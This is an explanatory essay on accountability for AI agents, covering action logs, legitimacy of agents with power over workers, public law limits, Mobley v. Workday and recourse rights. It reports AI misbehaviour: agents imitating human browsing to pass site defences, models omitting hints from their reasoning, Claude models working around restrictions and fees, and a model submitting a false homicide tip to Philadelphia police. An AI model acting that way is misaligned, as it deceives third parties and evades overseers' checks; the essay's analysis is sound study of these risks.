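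Developers published much more about their agents' abilities than about their safety. For 25 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no published results from internal safety tests, and for 23 they found no information about testing by outsiders. Only four had a system card (a developer's report on a system's abilities and risks) written for the agent itself. A report on the underlying model is not much of a substitute, because an agent's ability to do harm, such as emptying someone's bank account, depends on the tools, memory and permissions that a company adds.

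The index also found that most agents did not, by default, disclose to users or third parties that they were AI, and that some imitated human browsing to get past sites' defences. This was before Article 50 applied, so some developers may have changed their products since. Developers may also have run tests they didn't document publicly, but unpublished tests can't reassure the guesthouse owner or anyone else outside the company.

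### What a log can show

An action log is a record of the steps an agent took. Ana's log might show that the agent searched for hotels at 14:02, opened hotel B's page with a price of 540 euros, opened hotel A's page, and paid hotel A 590 euros at 14:04. This rules out the excuse that the agent never found the cheaper hotel. If Ana had to approve the payment, the log can also show what was on her screen when she did.

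The log contains only what someone chose to record. It may leave out the travel company's standing instructions, which could include an instruction to favour hotel A. It records the page the agent saw, but the information on that page may have been false. The travel company usually keeps the log, although it has the most to lose from a complete and accurate one.

AULA has a partial remedy. For each act, the legal interlock sends a record to a control system outside the agent, with the agent's identity, the clause applied, the verdict, the time and a digest of what the agent sent or received. A digest is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single character in the file produces a different code. If the travel company produces a doctored recording, it won't match the digest. The record also remains after the agent is deleted, which matters when a company runs an agent for only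 thirty seconds. The recording itself can stay encrypted, and people may open it only on terms agreed beforehand. Blycha and colleagues took this from aviation, where investigators can use cockpit voice recordings but others need an authority's permission. The restriction protects the guesthouse owner as well as Ana, because the recording would include the owner's messages too.

A matching digest proves that nobody has changed the recording since the system made the digest, but not that the recording was complete or true to begin with.

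Even with a complete log, it is harder to prove why an agent made a choice than to prove that the choice was allowed. AULA's verdicts can be replayed, because fixed rules applied to recorded inputs always give the same result. A replay can prove that the terms allowed a payment of 590 euros to hotel A, but not why the model preferred that hotel, because no rule made that choice.

An agent asked why it booked hotel A will reply that the hotel has a better location. A language model writes that answer as it writes any other text, by producing something that fits the question and the log available to it. It has no dependable access to the computation that led to the booking, so we should expect a fluent answer that fits the log whether or not the answer is true.

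Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, which seems more promising. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured option C. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Both models are old now and the rates will differ for newer ones, but an agent's reasoning could leave out a commission in the same way. A mention of the commission is therefore strong evidence against the agent, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the commission had no influence.

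A better test is to run the agent again with the commission moved to hotel B, much as Wu and colleagues swapped the sponsors in their experiments. If the bookings move to hotel B too, it doesn't matter what the agent says about locations. This test works only if somebody has kept the model version, the standing instructions, Ana's request and the pages the agent read, so it is more important to log those than any explanation from the agent.

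## Agents with power over people, and whether public law's limits carry over

An AI agent allots shifts to Marta, a receptionist at the Lisbon hotel. She didn't choose it, it doesn't act on her behalf, and she can't delete it the way Ana can delete her booking app if she dislikes what it does. If the agent puts Marta on nights for all of November, she has to work them or look for another job.

"Authority" means something different in each case. Ana's agent has authority to act for her, which she gave it and can withdraw. The shift agent has authority to act for the hotel, so if it gives Marta 38 hours next week, the hotel has to pay her for them. This doesn't show that the hotel has authority over Marta, meaning a right to direct her. The law of agency can't supply that right, because an agent only exercises rights its principal already has.

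Having power over people doesn't give an agent the right to rule them. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) defines power over people as the ability to significantly affect their interests, options or beliefs when they can't do the same in return. A mugger has power over a victim but no right to the wallet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains that philosophers call a ruler a de facto authority if people generally obey because they believe it has a right to rule. The ruler is a legitimate authority only if that belief is correct. Hotel staff who follow a rota because it came from "the system" treat the system as an authority, but they may be mistaken in thinking it has a right to direct them.

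Lazar measures power by how strongly it affects people (degree), how much of their lives it covers (scope), and how many people one party has power over (concentration). The shift agent strongly affects Marta's evenings but little else in her life, and it has this power over about twenty people. An agent that screens job applications for thousands of employers may affect each applicant less, but its power is far more concentrated.

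### Do people do better by following it?

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. Under his test, someone normally has authority over other people if they would act better on the reasons they already have by treating that person's directives as binding than by deciding for themselves. Traffic law is the standard example. Drivers already have reason not to crash, and they avoid crashes better by keeping to the side the law prescribes than by each picking a side.

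Marta has reasons to earn her wage, do her share of the unpopular shifts and collect her daughter from school. Say the staff used to arrange shifts among themselves, which left the desk empty six times a month and made Marta miss the school run four times. The agent predicts busy periods accurately and has information about everyone's commitments. Under its rota, the desk is never empty and Marta misses the school run once. The agent passes Raz's test here, largely because a rota works only if everyone follows the same one.

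But it passes only for some matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a manager whose instructions can override an employee's own view of what is efficient, but not her objection that the task is dangerous or immoral. Raz also excludes matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. A shift agent would therefore have no authority over Marta's friendships, even if it chose better friends than she does.

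An accurate agent can still serve the wrong person, since directives are supposed to rest on reasons that apply to the people who receive them. If the agent splits Marta's day into two three-hour shifts with a four-hour gap, it may have predicted the hotel's busy hours perfectly and cut the hotel's wage bill, but she does worse by following the schedule. McBride (2011) points out in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* that Raz also requires that she be able to know that the agent is the better judge. An excellent agent that keeps its methods and record secret fails this condition.

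### Who decides, and by what procedure

The philosopher Stephen Darwall objected to Raz's test with the example of a financial expert. A client might save more for retirement by doing whatever the expert says, but the expert has no right to the client's obedience. According to McBride, Raz replied that such an expert only offers an opinion. Once the client believes it, the expert no longer knows better than the client which fund to choose.

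That reply doesn't work for rotas, where the benefit comes from everyone following the same directive. If a hacker broke into the hotel's system and replaced the rota with a better one, Marta and her colleagues would do better by following it, but the hacker would still have no right to run the hotel.

Lazar holds that the exercise of power must pass three tests, which concern what it is for, how it is used, and who holds it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Google and Apple chose the privacy settings for contact tracing on nearly all smartphones. These settings prevented health authorities from combining the phone data with their own contact tracing. Lazar argues that even if the companies balanced privacy and health correctly, public health authorities in a democracy should have made that choice.

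Procedure matters to Marta even if this month's rota is excellent. The hotel could still tell the agent to give the worst shifts to anyone who has refused overtime. To her, this would look like a run of bad luck, and she might never learn the cause. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, would require limits on what the agent may decide, rules that staff know in advance, consistent treatment, and some way to challenge the results. These requirements protect her against future misuse of power. Raz's test does so only indirectly, by requiring that she be able to know the agent is reliable.

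It is harder to say who has the right to decide in a workplace. Lazar thinks the right to exercise power comes from the people subject to it, typically through democratic procedures. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) discusses the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who would hold employers to the same standards as states because both can back their orders with threats. Yet Lazar also accepts that some decisions properly belong to one person. Marta agreed in her contract that the hotel would set her shifts, so it probably doesn't need a staff vote on every rota. But she didn't agree to let the hotel decide anything else its software can decide, such as whether her sick days look suspicious.

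### The argument for carrying public law over

Officials have had to meet requirements of this kind for a long time. Sinha, in *A Public Administration Route to Algorithmic Transparency III*, complains that a focus on public law leaves out most automated decisions, including those in finance, insurance and private healthcare. The argument for extending its limits goes as follows:

1. Public law limits officials because their power is one-sided, involves discretion and is hard to escape.
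2. Some AI agents exercise power of this kind.
3. Therefore the reasons for public law's limits apply to those agents too.

The first premise may misdescribe public law. On another view, officials have special duties because they act in the name of the whole public, using its money and backed by its police. A hotel acts in its own name, so on this view it owes Marta only what it promised her and what employment law requires.

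English law gives this objection less support than one might expect. *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (Sales, 2025) explains that English public law developed without the concept of the state as a legal actor, and that courts controlled individual officials instead. Sales, a judge on the UK Supreme Court, also cites a parole case in which that court linked fair procedure to human dignity, reasoning that people regard themselves as responsible agents and so should have a chance to take part in decisions about them. That reasoning applies as much to a job applicant as to a prisoner. English courts have also imposed duties on private monopolies. In 1810 they held that the London Dock Company, which had the exclusive right to store certain wines before importers paid duty on them, could charge only a reasonable rent.

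Still, the objection is correct about some of the limits. Officials need a legal basis for everything they do because the power they use isn't their own. Private people may do whatever the law doesn't forbid, and it would be absurd if a hotel needed a statute to draw up a rota. Public law's limits therefore have more than one rationale, and those that depend on acting for the public don't carry over.

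### Leaving for another employer

Even if the first premise is sound, the second may fail because hotels compete for staff. Unlike someone dealing with a tax office, Marta can switch to a different hotel, and a hotel that treats its staff badly will have trouble keeping them.

This depends on how hard it is to leave. David Hume objected to the claim that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts his example of a man whom others have carried onto a ship, who doesn't consent to the captain's rule merely by refusing to jump into a stormy sea. Marta is much freer than that man if Lisbon's hotels badly need receptionists, but the difference is smaller if she has no savings and her daughter's school is around the corner.

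Applicants have a further problem, because the next employer they try may use the same agent. If ten hotels each invite one applicant in five to an interview and judge independently, a typical applicant who tries all ten has an 89% chance of at least one interview. If all ten use one agent with the same settings, it gives the same verdict on her every time, and her chance falls to 20%. Each hotel still interviews one applicant in five, but she gains nothing by applying to more than one. Competition between hotels doesn't help her much unless they use different agents.

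### Whose power is it?

Another objection to the second premise is that software has no power of its own, so only the company behind it can be subject to limits. Lazar thinks some systems do hold power. A system probably has power over people if it can affect them substantially, could have acted otherwise, and isn't under anyone else's effective control. *Governing the Algorithmic City* adds that a developer can also exercise its own power through the same system.

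*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* questions whether standards developed for human rulers fit algorithmic decision-makers. It argues that secret decision-making is illegitimate when it leads to violations of the public's rights and of obligations to the public. Algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to be subject to such obligations in the relevant sense, so the standards apply to them with less force.

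But if the power belongs entirely to the hotel, then the hotel has one-sided power over Marta and should observe the limits. The argument holds even if the software owes her nothing, so the limits should apply to whoever controls the agent. This is difficult to apply when an employer and a supplier each control part of the agent and both deny having made the decision.

### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to process job applications. Derek Mobley sued the company in federal court in California in 2023, alleging that its recommendation system discriminated against applicants by race, age and disability. Four other plaintiffs, all over forty, say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and that employers rejected them almost every time without an interview.

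Workday says it only supplies software and that the employers made all the disputed decisions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday might be liable as the employers' agent. Federal discrimination law covers agents, and the employers had allegedly delegated their traditional task of rejecting candidates to Workday. The agent on this theory is the company, so the court didn't have to decide whether software can be an agent. This use of agency law is unusual because it protects people who are subject to an agent's decisions.

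In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed the age discrimination claims against Workday to proceed as a collective action that other applicants could join. The group could include hundreds of millions of people, but Lin said, "Allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice" (Mealey's, *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*). Lin also thought that a low score could amount to a recommendation not to hire an applicant.

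More than 15,000 people have since joined. Law360's case page, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, shows that in June 2026 Workday failed to get the claims under California law dismissed. In July it failed to get permission for an immediate appeal on whether applicants can sue over practices that unintentionally disadvantage older people. On 10 November it asked Lin to break up the collective, arguing that there was no evidence its AI had scored the people in it. It also opposed separate class actions that it said would cover millions of applicants. The hearing on the collective is set for 9 March 2027 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

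The November filings also bear on whether applicants can escape a rejection by applying elsewhere. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, but Workday says that two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer chooses whether and how to use them. If so, power over applicants is less concentrated than the number of customers suggests. Ten employers might reach ten different verdicts, and an applicant's chance of at least one interview would be closer to 89% than to 20%. Applicants can't find out which figure is closer to the truth, because they don't know which features an employer has switched on.

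Mills reports that since October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, so an employer there can't escape liability by blaming the software.

### Which limits carry over

Countries differ a great deal in how they regulate automated government decisions, but della Cananea (2026) finds that they share some basic limits, among them legality, due process, transparency and human supervision. Four more specific limits carry over to different extents, depending on who uses the agent:

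| Limit | Government | Dominant company | Small firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis for the power | Yes | No, but it should publish its rules | No |
| No unauthorised delegation of discretion | Yes | In part: a person reviews serious decisions | No |
| Impartiality | Yes | When it settles disputes | Only as discrimination law requires |
| Reasons | Yes, except in simple, minor cases | For serious decisions | Only where existing law requires them |

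Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why a government needs a legal basis even when its software works as designed. In the second half of the 2010s, the government looked for overpaid benefit recipients by comparing their yearly income from tax records with the income they had reported each fortnight. Where the two didn't match, it often spread the yearly figure evenly over the year.

Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged people's yearly income across fortnights to decide whether they had been overpaid benefits. If someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income for the other half, the scheme would average her A$26,000 over the whole year and treat her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight she was out of work. The government could then demand benefits back unless she found her old payslips. In 2019 it conceded in court that a debt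 calculated this way had no proper legal basis, and a royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023. Robodebt used simple arithmetic rather than AI, but it would have been just as unlawful for an AI agent to do the same calculation without error.

A company doesn't need a statute, but a dominant one should have to publish the rules its agents apply. A government that wants people to obey its laws has to publish them, because people can't follow a law they don't know about. *Governing the Algorithmic City* points out that software can enforce unpublished rules by removing the options its designers don't want people to have. If the agent never offers Marta a day shift, for example, nobody has to tell her there's a rule against it. Publication is less necessary in a small hotel, where she can ask the manager.

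### Handing over an official's judgment

When a statute gives a decision to a particular official, the official may get help with it but may not hand over the judgment. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, describes *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a proposed development on land that First Nations women considered sacred. The minister had relied on a summary of the submissions. The court ruled that this wasn't enough, because a minister who reads only a summary is considering someone else's view of the submissions. British and Australian courts can also review a decision if the official relied too heavily on technology and exercised no discretion, but American law has no equivalent doctrine.

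Sales cites a 2024 survey by the UK's National Audit Office in which 70% of government bodies were piloting or planning to use AI. Some government AI systems only provide information. They don't decide anyone's case, but their advice can still be harmful. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes how New York City's MyCity chatbot wrongly told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips.

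A system planned for unemployment benefits in Nevada comes much closer to deciding claims. As Pasquale described the plan in November 2025, the system, built on a Google service, would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim, and supply an analysis. At least one human referee would review each recommendation, then sign or revise it. The state hopes to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

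The system formally has little autonomy, because nothing happens until a referee signs. But people speak at around 150 words a minute, so a one-hour hearing produces a transcript of roughly 9,000 words, which takes more than half an hour to read. If the five minutes include the review, the referee is relying on a summary, much as the Australian minister did. As the system saves more time, the referee has less opportunity to decide the case.

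Automation has advantages when an office handles a huge number of cases. Sales notes that software can compare each decision with all the earlier ones to make sure that similar cases are treated alike, while a human official can't. Pasquale accepts automated decisions when the stakes are low and the facts are simple, as with a fishing licence, provided that people can appeal to a human. But a disputed benefit claim often depends on whether a witness is telling the truth, and a claimant who loses may be unable to pay the rent.

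Private companies mostly aren't subject to this limit. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) asks why Magistrate Smith, rather than anyone else, is entitled to set bail. Smith's right to decide comes from the law, so Smith can't hand the decision to a neighbour or a program. The hotel's manager has no such public appointment, so using software to judge applicants doesn't betray any public trust.

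The law of agency also has a rule against unauthorised delegation, but it protects the principal. If a recruiter secretly passes job applications for a hotel to an AI agent, only the hotel can complain under this rule, not the applicants. Public law's practical concern that a case may never reach anyone able to make an exception should carry over to dominant companies. Before a big booking platform closes the account of a guesthouse owner who depends on it, a person should have to review the decision. For a small firm rejecting an ordinary application, the burden of such a review would outweigh the benefit.

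### Impartiality and reasons

Officials may not decide cases in which they have a stake. Software has no money to gain from its decisions, and Sales counts its potential freedom from whim as an advantage, but it can still serve someone else's interests. If a government tells its agent to reject enough benefit claims to meet a savings target, the agent isn't impartial, even if it treats claimants consistently.

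A private company nearly always has a stake in its own decisions, so a strict rule against deciding matters in which it has a stake would prevent it from running its business. The rule makes more sense when the company settles a dispute between others. If a dominant booking platform uses an agent to decide whether a guest or a hotel should bear the cost of a cancelled stay, the agent shouldn't favour whichever brings in more commission. A small hotel can usually hire the owner's niece, but no employer may discriminate unlawfully. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to stop using the theory that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects alone. That order makes private lawsuits such as Mobley's against Workday more important.

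American courts require an agency to show "a rational connection between the facts found and the choice made", in words from a leading case that Pasquale quotes. The agency must also give its true reasons, not a justification it thought of later. AI agents can easily appear to meet this duty, because a model can write a sensible explanation for almost any decision. But the Anthropic experiments with hints showed that even a model's written reasoning often leaves out what influenced it, which makes the duty hard to fulfil. The people who use an agent should therefore have to provide evidence that can be checked, such as the criteria, the data about the applicant, and the results of running her application again with one detail changed.

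Even a correct explanation may not help an applicant much. If she learns that two more years of experience would have got her an interview, she still can't tell whether the requirement is sensible, or how many parents it excludes because they took time off to raise children. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, argues that such explanations, and transparency about the system itself, are meant to empower people but leave them in a problematic position of dependence. Lazar thinks that the powerful owe explanations to the whole political community, because its members need to be able to check whether the powerful are acting properly. Regulators and researchers would need figures on how an agent treats different groups, as well as the explanations given to individuals.

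A small hotel that rejects applicants without using AI usually doesn't have to tell them why, and buying an AI agent shouldn't by itself change that. But if thousands of small hotels buy the same agent, its supplier holds the concentrated power and should have to publish the agent's criteria and test results, which it can do once for everyone.

### Are AI agents like administrative agencies?

Legislatures often give power to agencies that know more than the legislators do and may drift from their original purpose. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, sees the same two problems in AI systems and suggests borrowing the solutions used for agencies. Caputo writes about decisions on AI itself, such as when a company should test a model for dangers, but the same methods would also suit Marta's rota.

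American law requires the legislature to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The hotel could similarly tell its agent to keep two people at the desk, leave eleven hours between shifts and share out the nights equally. Agencies need explicit permission for major decisions, so the shift agent shouldn't be able to cut people's hours permanently because it has found a cheaper arrangement. Agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before adopting it, and the hotel could do the same before changing the agent's goals. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that courts need not defer to an agency's reading of the statute it administers, and an AI agent likewise shouldn't have the last word on the limits of its own authority.

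The comparison works less well for enforcement. The people in an agency can refuse an unlawful order, resign or talk to a journalist. They also can't all make the same mistake overnight, whereas a faulty update can change every copy of an AI agent at once. Courts review agencies slowly, which is tolerable when an agency issues a few rules a year, but an AI agent could revise its rota every minute.

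Caputo hopes researchers will eventually be able to examine a model's reasoning more thoroughly than anyone can examine an official's. The experiments with hints give reason to doubt this, but auditors can at least rerun an agent's decision with one detail changed, which they can't do with an official's decision.

The biggest difference is where the power comes from. Voters elect the legislature, which creates the agency and can abolish it. A company doesn't acquire this mandate by copying an agency's procedures. *Governing the Algorithmic City* cites the Oversight Board that Facebook set up to review its decisions about users' posts. The board's procedures seem impeccable and its decisions are often reasonable, but its authority comes from Facebook's decision to create it. Marta's hotel can at least point to her contract when it tells her to work on Sunday. A dominant platform can point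 to its terms of service, but these are weak evidence of consent if the people who accepted them had no alternative.

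## How people can contest and undo what an agent did

Marta's shift agent keeps giving her nights because the hotel's records wrongly list her as having no children. Limits on the hotel's power won't help her until somebody corrects that entry and changes the rota. Recourse is the means by which a person can question, correct or reverse what an agent did, or get compensation for it. It comes in several forms:

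- Stopping the agent ends whatever it is still doing, but leaves what it has already done.
- Correcting a record changes the data behind a decision, such as the entry about Marta's daughter.
- Reversing an act restores the earlier position as far as possible, for example by cancelling a booking or reopening an application.
- Review by a human means that a person looks at the case again. It is a way of deciding whether to grant one of the other forms, and achieves nothing if the reviewer has no power to grant them.
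- Compensation pays for what nobody can undo, such as the nights Marta has already worked.

Recourse is different from explanation and liability. If the hotel tells Marta why the agent chose her for nights, she knows what to object to but still has to work them. Liability determines who must legally bear a loss. The travel company may well owe Ana 40 euros for overspending, but if she has to sue in another country to get it, she will probably let it go. She can also have recourse when nobody is liable. For example, if a hotel offers free cancellation until Friday, she can cancel until then regardless of whose fault the booking was.

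### Hearings, calibration and the right to object

American lawyers worked on this problem well before AI agents existed. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Citron examined software that government agencies used to decide on benefits. Colorado's system asked people applying for food stamps whether they were beggars, and applied unlawful income limits to breast cancer patients. It kept no audit trail (a record of the facts and rules behind each step), so a claimant who got a hearing could hardly show where the system had gone wrong. Hearing officers also tended to assume the computer was right.

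Citron would require audit trails, train hearing officers to expect errors, and make them explain in writing how far they relied on the system. She would also have independent experts write test cases for agencies to run before launch and after every policy change. A hotel that followed these proposals would log each step its screening agent took, test the agent after updates, and have the manager write down the reasons for agreeing with a rejection. A small hotel would have to get the logging and testing from its supplier.

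Citron also wants courts to weigh the cost of a hearing against the benefit to everyone affected by the same error. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court told courts to weigh what a person stands to lose, and how far an extra procedure would reduce errors, against what the procedure costs. Suppose an expert charges $20,000 to examine a program that wrongly cut one family's benefits by $500. The fee is far more than that family lost, but far less than the $500,000 lost in total if the same fault affected 1,000 families. This argument is strongest for fixed rules, which repeat a mistake exactly. A language model's mistake may depend on the wording of a single application, in which case fixing it helps fewer people.

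The legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that people need a human to decide. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), which is mainly about government, Huq considers several grounds for such a right, including accuracy and people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons. He finds that none of them justifies it in general. Human officials also make mistakes, and they can't always say what moved them. Huq instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". Roughly, predictions are calibrated if they match how often things happen, so that of 100 people whom an agent gives a 70% chance of doing a job well, about 70 do.

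A deployer would then have to measure results and correct the agent when they drift. That is good advice for any hotel that screens thousands of people, but the hotel never finds out how the applicants it rejected would have done in the job. An agent can also be well calibrated across all applicants and still misread one woman's CV.

*The Right to Contest AI* (2021), by Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, deals better with the misread CV. They argue that people need an individual right to contest AI decisions, in addition to rules for whole systems. The right can be written as a vague standard or a precise rule, and it can cover only the procedure or also define what counts as a valid objection. A deployer would have to tell people that they can object, give them somewhere to do so, and have someone decide on the objection. This is compatible with most of what Huq wants, since an agent could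 still make the original decision.

A deployer might use its terms of service to avoid all this. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) opposes letting people sign away such protections, even if some calculation suggests they would be better off. That seems right for a job or a benefit, where refusing the terms means going without, but it matters less for a minor dispute, such as one over a hotel breakfast.

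### Ana tries to cancel

Suppose the 640-euro room was non-refundable, and Ana notices the booking an hour later. She can ask the travel company to fix its agent's mistake, or ask the hotel to waive the charge. If both refuse, she can turn to her bank.

Under the EU's 2015 payment services directive, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. Customers have up to 13 months to report the payment, and the bank can't refuse a refund just by showing that somebody used the right card details. But Ana gave the app her card so that it could pay hotels. Her bank will probably answer that she authorised the payment and should take up the 40 euros with the travel company.

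Another rule in the directive suits Ana better. A customer can reclaim a card payment within eight weeks if the authorisation didn't state the exact amount and the seller took more than the customer could reasonably have expected. Ana set a limit of 600 euros and never approved a particular price. The bank could reply that her agent approved exactly 640 euros at the checkout. The outcome then depends on whether Ana's approval or the agent's counts, and the directive's drafters weren't thinking of shopping agents.

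American law applies the law of agency to card disputes. A credit card customer owes at most $50 for unauthorised use, which the statute defines as use by someone without "actual, implied, or apparent authority". For debit cards, anyone the customer gave the card to counts as authorised until the customer tells the bank otherwise. An American in Ana's position would therefore usually lose a dispute, whether the law treats the software as her agent or as her tool.

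American credit card customers can also dispute billing errors, such as a wrong amount or goods that never arrived. They have 60 days from the statement. The card company must acknowledge the complaint within 30 days and settle it within two billing cycles or 90 days, whichever is shorter. Kaminski and Urban use this law as an example of a precise rule for contesting decisions. Its best feature is that the customer may withhold the disputed sum until the dispute is settled.

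It doesn't help Ana, because the hotel charged exactly the price it had shown. Legislators could add payments above a customer's signed limit to the list of errors. Banks could check this in seconds if the agent carried a signed mandate. If the hotel had seen the mandate, it should lose the payment. If the agent never showed it, the hotel did nothing wrong and the travel company should refund her.

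### An applicant asks for a second look

Sofia applies for a reception job at a hotel in Lisbon. The hotel's agent ranks her 41st of 60 applicants, and the manager reads only the top eight applications. The agent missed her four years at another hotel because her job title was in Polish.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives the example of online recruiting without human intervention. A company may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law permits it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view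 and contest the decision.

The hotel may say that its manager makes the decisions. She does decide who gets the job, but no person made a decision about Sofia. Under guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, token human involvement isn't enough, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result.

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice make Article 22 harder to avoid. In one, from 2023, the court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it. The German credit agency SCHUFA had argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. Sofia could therefore have these rights directly against a supplier that builds its own scores of applicants. If the supplier only processes data on the hotel's instructions, the duty would stay with the hotel.

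The 2025 ruling concerned a phone company that refused a customer in Austria a contract costing about ten euros a month because of a credit score from Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system actually used their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. One acceptable way to explain it is to say how different data would have changed the result. If Sofia were told "With four years of hotel experience you would have ranked sixth", she would know exactly what to contest.

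Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects someone. It covers recruitment and, unlike the GDPR's Article 22, applies even when a human makes the final decision. It does not give people a right to a new decision.

Article 86 seems to apply already, though this is a little uncertain. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the July amendments that delayed the duties for high-risk systems concern the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) explains that the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026. Article 86 also refers directly to the Act's list of uses, which supports this reading. A hotel could still object that the article defining high-risk systems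 is in the postponed part, so no recruitment system is legally high-risk yet. The duty to tell applicants about such systems starts only in December 2027, so until then Sofia may have a right to ask about an agent without knowing that it exists.

Time is a more practical obstacle. The GDPR gives a company one month to answer a request and lets it take two more in complicated cases. If the hotel fills the post in three weeks, Sofia may get a correct answer after the job is gone. She would benefit more from a rule that let her correct her record before the hotel made an offer.

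### How well human reviewers do

Article 22 relies on a person noticing what the software got wrong. *Automation bias* (2012), a review by Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt, pooled studies of people using software that gives advice, most of it medical. Wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with having no advice. But *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, found that participants, some of them Dutch civil servants, didn't follow advice from an algorithm more than the same advice from a human expert.

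Reviewers do better when they know something the software doesn't. For *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had made the software display some wrong risk scores. Staff had heard the callers and could look up families' records. They were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even though overriding a recommendation could require a supervisor's approval.

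The order in which reviewers see information also matters. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), by Ujué Agudo and colleagues, reports experiments in which people judged fictional defendants with help from a supposed AI. Wrong advice harmed their judgments more when they saw it before forming their own opinion. The Lisbon manager should therefore read Sofia's CV before she sees the number 41, a change that costs the hotel nothing.

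Published appeal rates suggest that a bigger problem is how few people ask for a review. Under Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide public health cover to older and disabled Americans. According to the health research organisation KFF, these insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. The figures cover all refusals, whether or not software played a role.

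So appeals changed fewer than ten of every hundred refusals. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the success rate doesn't mean that four in five refusals were wrong. But if even a quarter of the unchallenged refusals were wrong, that would be 22 of every hundred refusals, more than twice as many as appeals corrected. A deployer that waits for complaints will miss most of its agent's mistakes. That is a strong reason to add the testing that Citron and Huq want.

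### The false tip in Philadelphia

Ana and Sofia at least know that something went wrong and whom to write to. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and the police didn't know that anything had gone wrong or whom to write to.

The model was making up and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages during an automated test. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model claimed in the police's online form to recall "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the website gave no description of a suspect. It left the name and contact fields empty. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled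 out submitting forms.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and alerted the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic's own report dates the alert to 8 October. The police hadn't known about the tip until then, Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had passed it on for investigation. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

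Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes the tip alongside cases in which Claude models exploited software flaws and got around fees. Anthropic calls the real-world impact of all of them "minimal". It attributes most of the cases to persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. It thinks the tip was different, because the model seems to have been producing sample text, not trying to mislead anyone. That may be true, but a detective reading the tip could not have known it.

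The delay arose partly from the order in which Anthropic searched. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts in July, starting with cybersecurity tests. It looked for severe incidents before lesser ones and was still searching in October. It has since shut down the test that produced the tip and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works.

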